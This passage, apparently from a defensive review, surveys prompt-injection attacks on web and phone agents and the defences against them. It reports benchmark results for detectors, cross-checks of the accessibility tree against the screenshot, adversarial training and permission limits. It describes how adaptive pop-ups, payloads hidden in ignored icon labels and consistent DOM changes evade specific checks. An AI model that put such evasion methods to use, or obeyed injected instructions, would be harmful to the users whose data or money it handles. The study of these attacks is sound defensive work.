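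The probe did worse on text, with an AUC of 0.705 for instructions in the accessibility tree. A classifier that used only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000. Adding an instruction always makes the input longer, so a classifier could pass this test without using the meaning of the text. A probe trained only on text attacks scored 0.512 on screenshots, about the same as guessing, so a detector developed for one input may not work on the other.

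*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with SnapGuard in an independent test. The test used pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in, prove that the visitor was human or allow notifications. The button led to a malicious page or download, but the screenshot didn't show its destination. The test used two agents, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other received screenshots and a list of page elements.

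The researchers first used fixed pop-ups. They then let an automated attacker that knew how each defence worked revise the pop-ups' wording and appearance, with up to ten attempts per page. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as typing into the fake sign-in page.

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Combined-input agent, fixed | Combined-input agent, adaptive |
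|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | – | 89.3 | – |
| SnapGuard | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's instructions | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pop-ups came from its test for smooth images. Plain borders around the combined-input agent's screenshots had pushed most pages below that test's threshold. SnapGuard looked effective against these pop-ups, but most of its protection disappeared once the attacker changed the pages' appearance. The detectors from WAInjectBench raised no alarms on the fixed pop-ups.

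Zhang and colleagues also found that the screenshot agent with SnapGuard reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the fixed attacks that used such a page. The agent never interacted with the page, because SnapGuard flagged it first as nearly empty. All the successful attacks were downloads that needed only one click. Against the adaptive attacker, the agent interacted with the malicious page in 83.3% of runs.

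Retraining a different detector, WARD, on these attacks reduced their success rate to zero. But the retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the combined-input agent.

### Comparing the tree with the screenshot

When an agent receives both text and screenshots, software can compare them before the model acts. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest flagging anything in the accessibility tree that is missing from the screen. In their phone tests, giving the model both inputs didn't reliably stop hidden-text attacks, so the comparison probably has to be a separate step.

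Some checks for hidden text don't need an image. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes software that reads the style of each piece of text from the browser and looks for text that is almost transparent or extremely small. The prototype doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it would miss the pale grey line on the kettle page.

The table shows what a simple comparison would find on a shopping page.

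| Content | In the tree? | In the screenshot? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden from shoppers | Yes | No | Flagged |
| Words printed in a product photograph | No | Yes | Flagged |
| "Add to basket" label on a basket icon | Yes | No | Flagged, though harmless |
| Malicious instruction in a visible review | Yes | Yes | Not flagged |
| Fake sign-in form added to the page | Yes | Yes | Not flagged |

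Ordinary pages contain many mismatches, so a practical check would have to ignore some of them, such as short labels on icons. An attacker could then put the payload in one of those labels.

The last row describes a more basic limitation. Both views come from the same DOM, so one change to the page can alter both consistently. Liu and colleagues designed their attacks on the Gemma agent this way. The fake form appears in both views with matching words, so comparing them reveals no conflict. Wu and colleagues' check of captions against images has the same weakness.

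In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a related check in which software compared what a model found in a screenshot with the DOM. The check blocked a fake cookie notice inside a simple advertising image because the DOM still identified the surrounding frame as an advertisement. It failed against interactive advertisements, whose own code could make the DOM describe the frame as a cookie notice. Changes to an advertisement's pixels also got through, even when another model checked the result.

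Requiring several sources to agree can also make an agent less useful. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proposes a gate that allows an action only if evidence from the DOM, the accessibility tree or OCR supports it. When the gate didn't check the tree against the DOM, invented tree elements got past it in 25% of tests. In a separate test, removing either the OCR or the tree evidence let no unsafe actions through but lowered success on safe tasks to 66.7%, because some tasks depended on the missing source.

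### Training the model to stay on task

Training can reduce adoption when a payload reaches the model. Liu and colleagues used a three-stage method to train Gemma-3-12B, a smaller version of the model in their experiment on input channels. The agent received a screenshot and a tree, and the attacks appeared in both.

The model first imitated successful recordings from the 27-billion-parameter version. The researchers then gave it pages containing attacks, paired with reasoning that focused on the user's task and never mentioned the attack. In the last stage, the model wrote attacks in one role and, as the agent, tried to complete tasks in the other. The agent received a reward of +1 for finishing the task without leaking private data and −1 for any other outcome, so it gained nothing by refusing to act.

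The researchers tested the trained model on about 100 VisualWebArena tasks, none of which were in its training data. They also tested a written security warning, both alone and combined with the training. The table gives results under attack, as percentages of tasks.

| Defence | Private data leaked | Task completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| Written warning | 8.2 | 3.1 |
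| Adversarial training | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Training and warning | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Training roughly halved the leak rate, a drop of about three standard errors. About three-quarters of the improvement came in the last stage. The number of completed tasks rose by only about four, which could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer on new tasks from the simpler MiniWob++ collection, with many more runs. The completion rate rose from 14.0% to 25.7%, and leaks fell from 18.9% to 10.8%.

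The written warning alone prevented more leaks than the training did. Liu and colleagues argue that the warning made the agent too cautious to act, but the evidence is weak. The drop in completion rate from 6.2% to 3.1% is about three tasks, and the warning didn't lower the rate on MiniWob++. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, three published warnings left the attack success rate at or above its undefended level.

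These results come from a small model that completed few tasks even with training. They also don't show whether the training worked better against payloads in the tree or in the screenshot, because every attack used both.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Some defences assume the agent may adopt a malicious instruction, and try to stop it from causing harm. DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it was better at rejecting requests for permissions than at stopping the agent from typing into a fake sign-in page, because typing looked more like ordinary work. It also raised alarms in 43 of 60 safe runs with the combined-input agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent.

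Foerster and colleagues use a stricter design that separates planning from looking at the screen. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the program, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is. This second model can't add steps, so a malicious review can't make the agent send an email unless the plan already includes sending one.

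An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, which the researchers call branch steering. In the fake cookie notice attack, the plan included closing cookie notices, so the program clicked on the advertisement.

Planning a task before seeing the screen is difficult. The plans for desktop tasks averaged 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that never arose. Foerster and colleagues report that the design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, counting a task as completed if at least one of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the rate was 28%.

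Asking the user to confirm consequential actions is a simpler measure that works with any input. If the user refuses, the agent does not act, whether the attacker's instruction came through a hidden label, faint text in a screenshot or an altered photograph.

A request for confirmation has to come before the harmful step and show what that step will do. In Zhang and colleagues' download attacks, a single click was enough for the attack to succeed, so a confirmation at checkout would have come too late. The screenshot didn't show where the button led, but the browser could read the destination from the page and include it in the request. Confirmation is weaker against attacks that imitate normal work, such as Liao and colleagues' invisible form field. Frequent requests may also lead people to approve them without reading.

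Limiting an agent's permissions can protect users even when they aren't paying attention. An agent buying a kettle could have a spending limit of £40 and no access to the user's email or files. A malicious review might still make it buy a bad kettle, but these limits would have stopped the theft of one-time passwords through the Comet browser, which relied on access to the user's email.

For phone agents, Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend checking actions that cross from one app to another. For example, if the user has asked for a summary of a note and the agent tries to open Android's settings, the software should consult a policy or ask the user. They also suggest marking any goal that came from a web page, message or note as untrusted for the rest of the task. They didn't test these measures.

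### Developers' safeguards and published results

Commercial products combine models trained to resist attacks with separate safeguards, so a model tested alone can give different results from the full product. Anthropic's published tests of its Claude for Chrome extension compare several models without safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. The attacker in those tests tried and combined many known techniques.

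Repeated attempts made attacks much more likely to succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks in a graphical interface succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded by then, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others.

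Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that this was where the model's safety as an agent improved most over Opus 4.8, across coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% in similar conditions. The Decoder describes this result as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, so it may not hold for the same model in another company's agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

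TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attackers typed malicious instructions directly into the conversation, but a higher one when the instructions came through tools or outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that operates websites. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

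Anthropic's system card from June 2026 has separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, but these categories don't correspond to text, screenshot and combined input. Computer use relies on screenshots, while a browser agent may also read the page's text, but the two also differ in their tools, tasks and safeguards. Results can vary widely between such categories. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded even without safeguards, compared with the 78.6% in a graphical interface. The difference can't be attributed to screenshots, because the coding agent also had far fewer ways to encounter an attacker's content or act on it.
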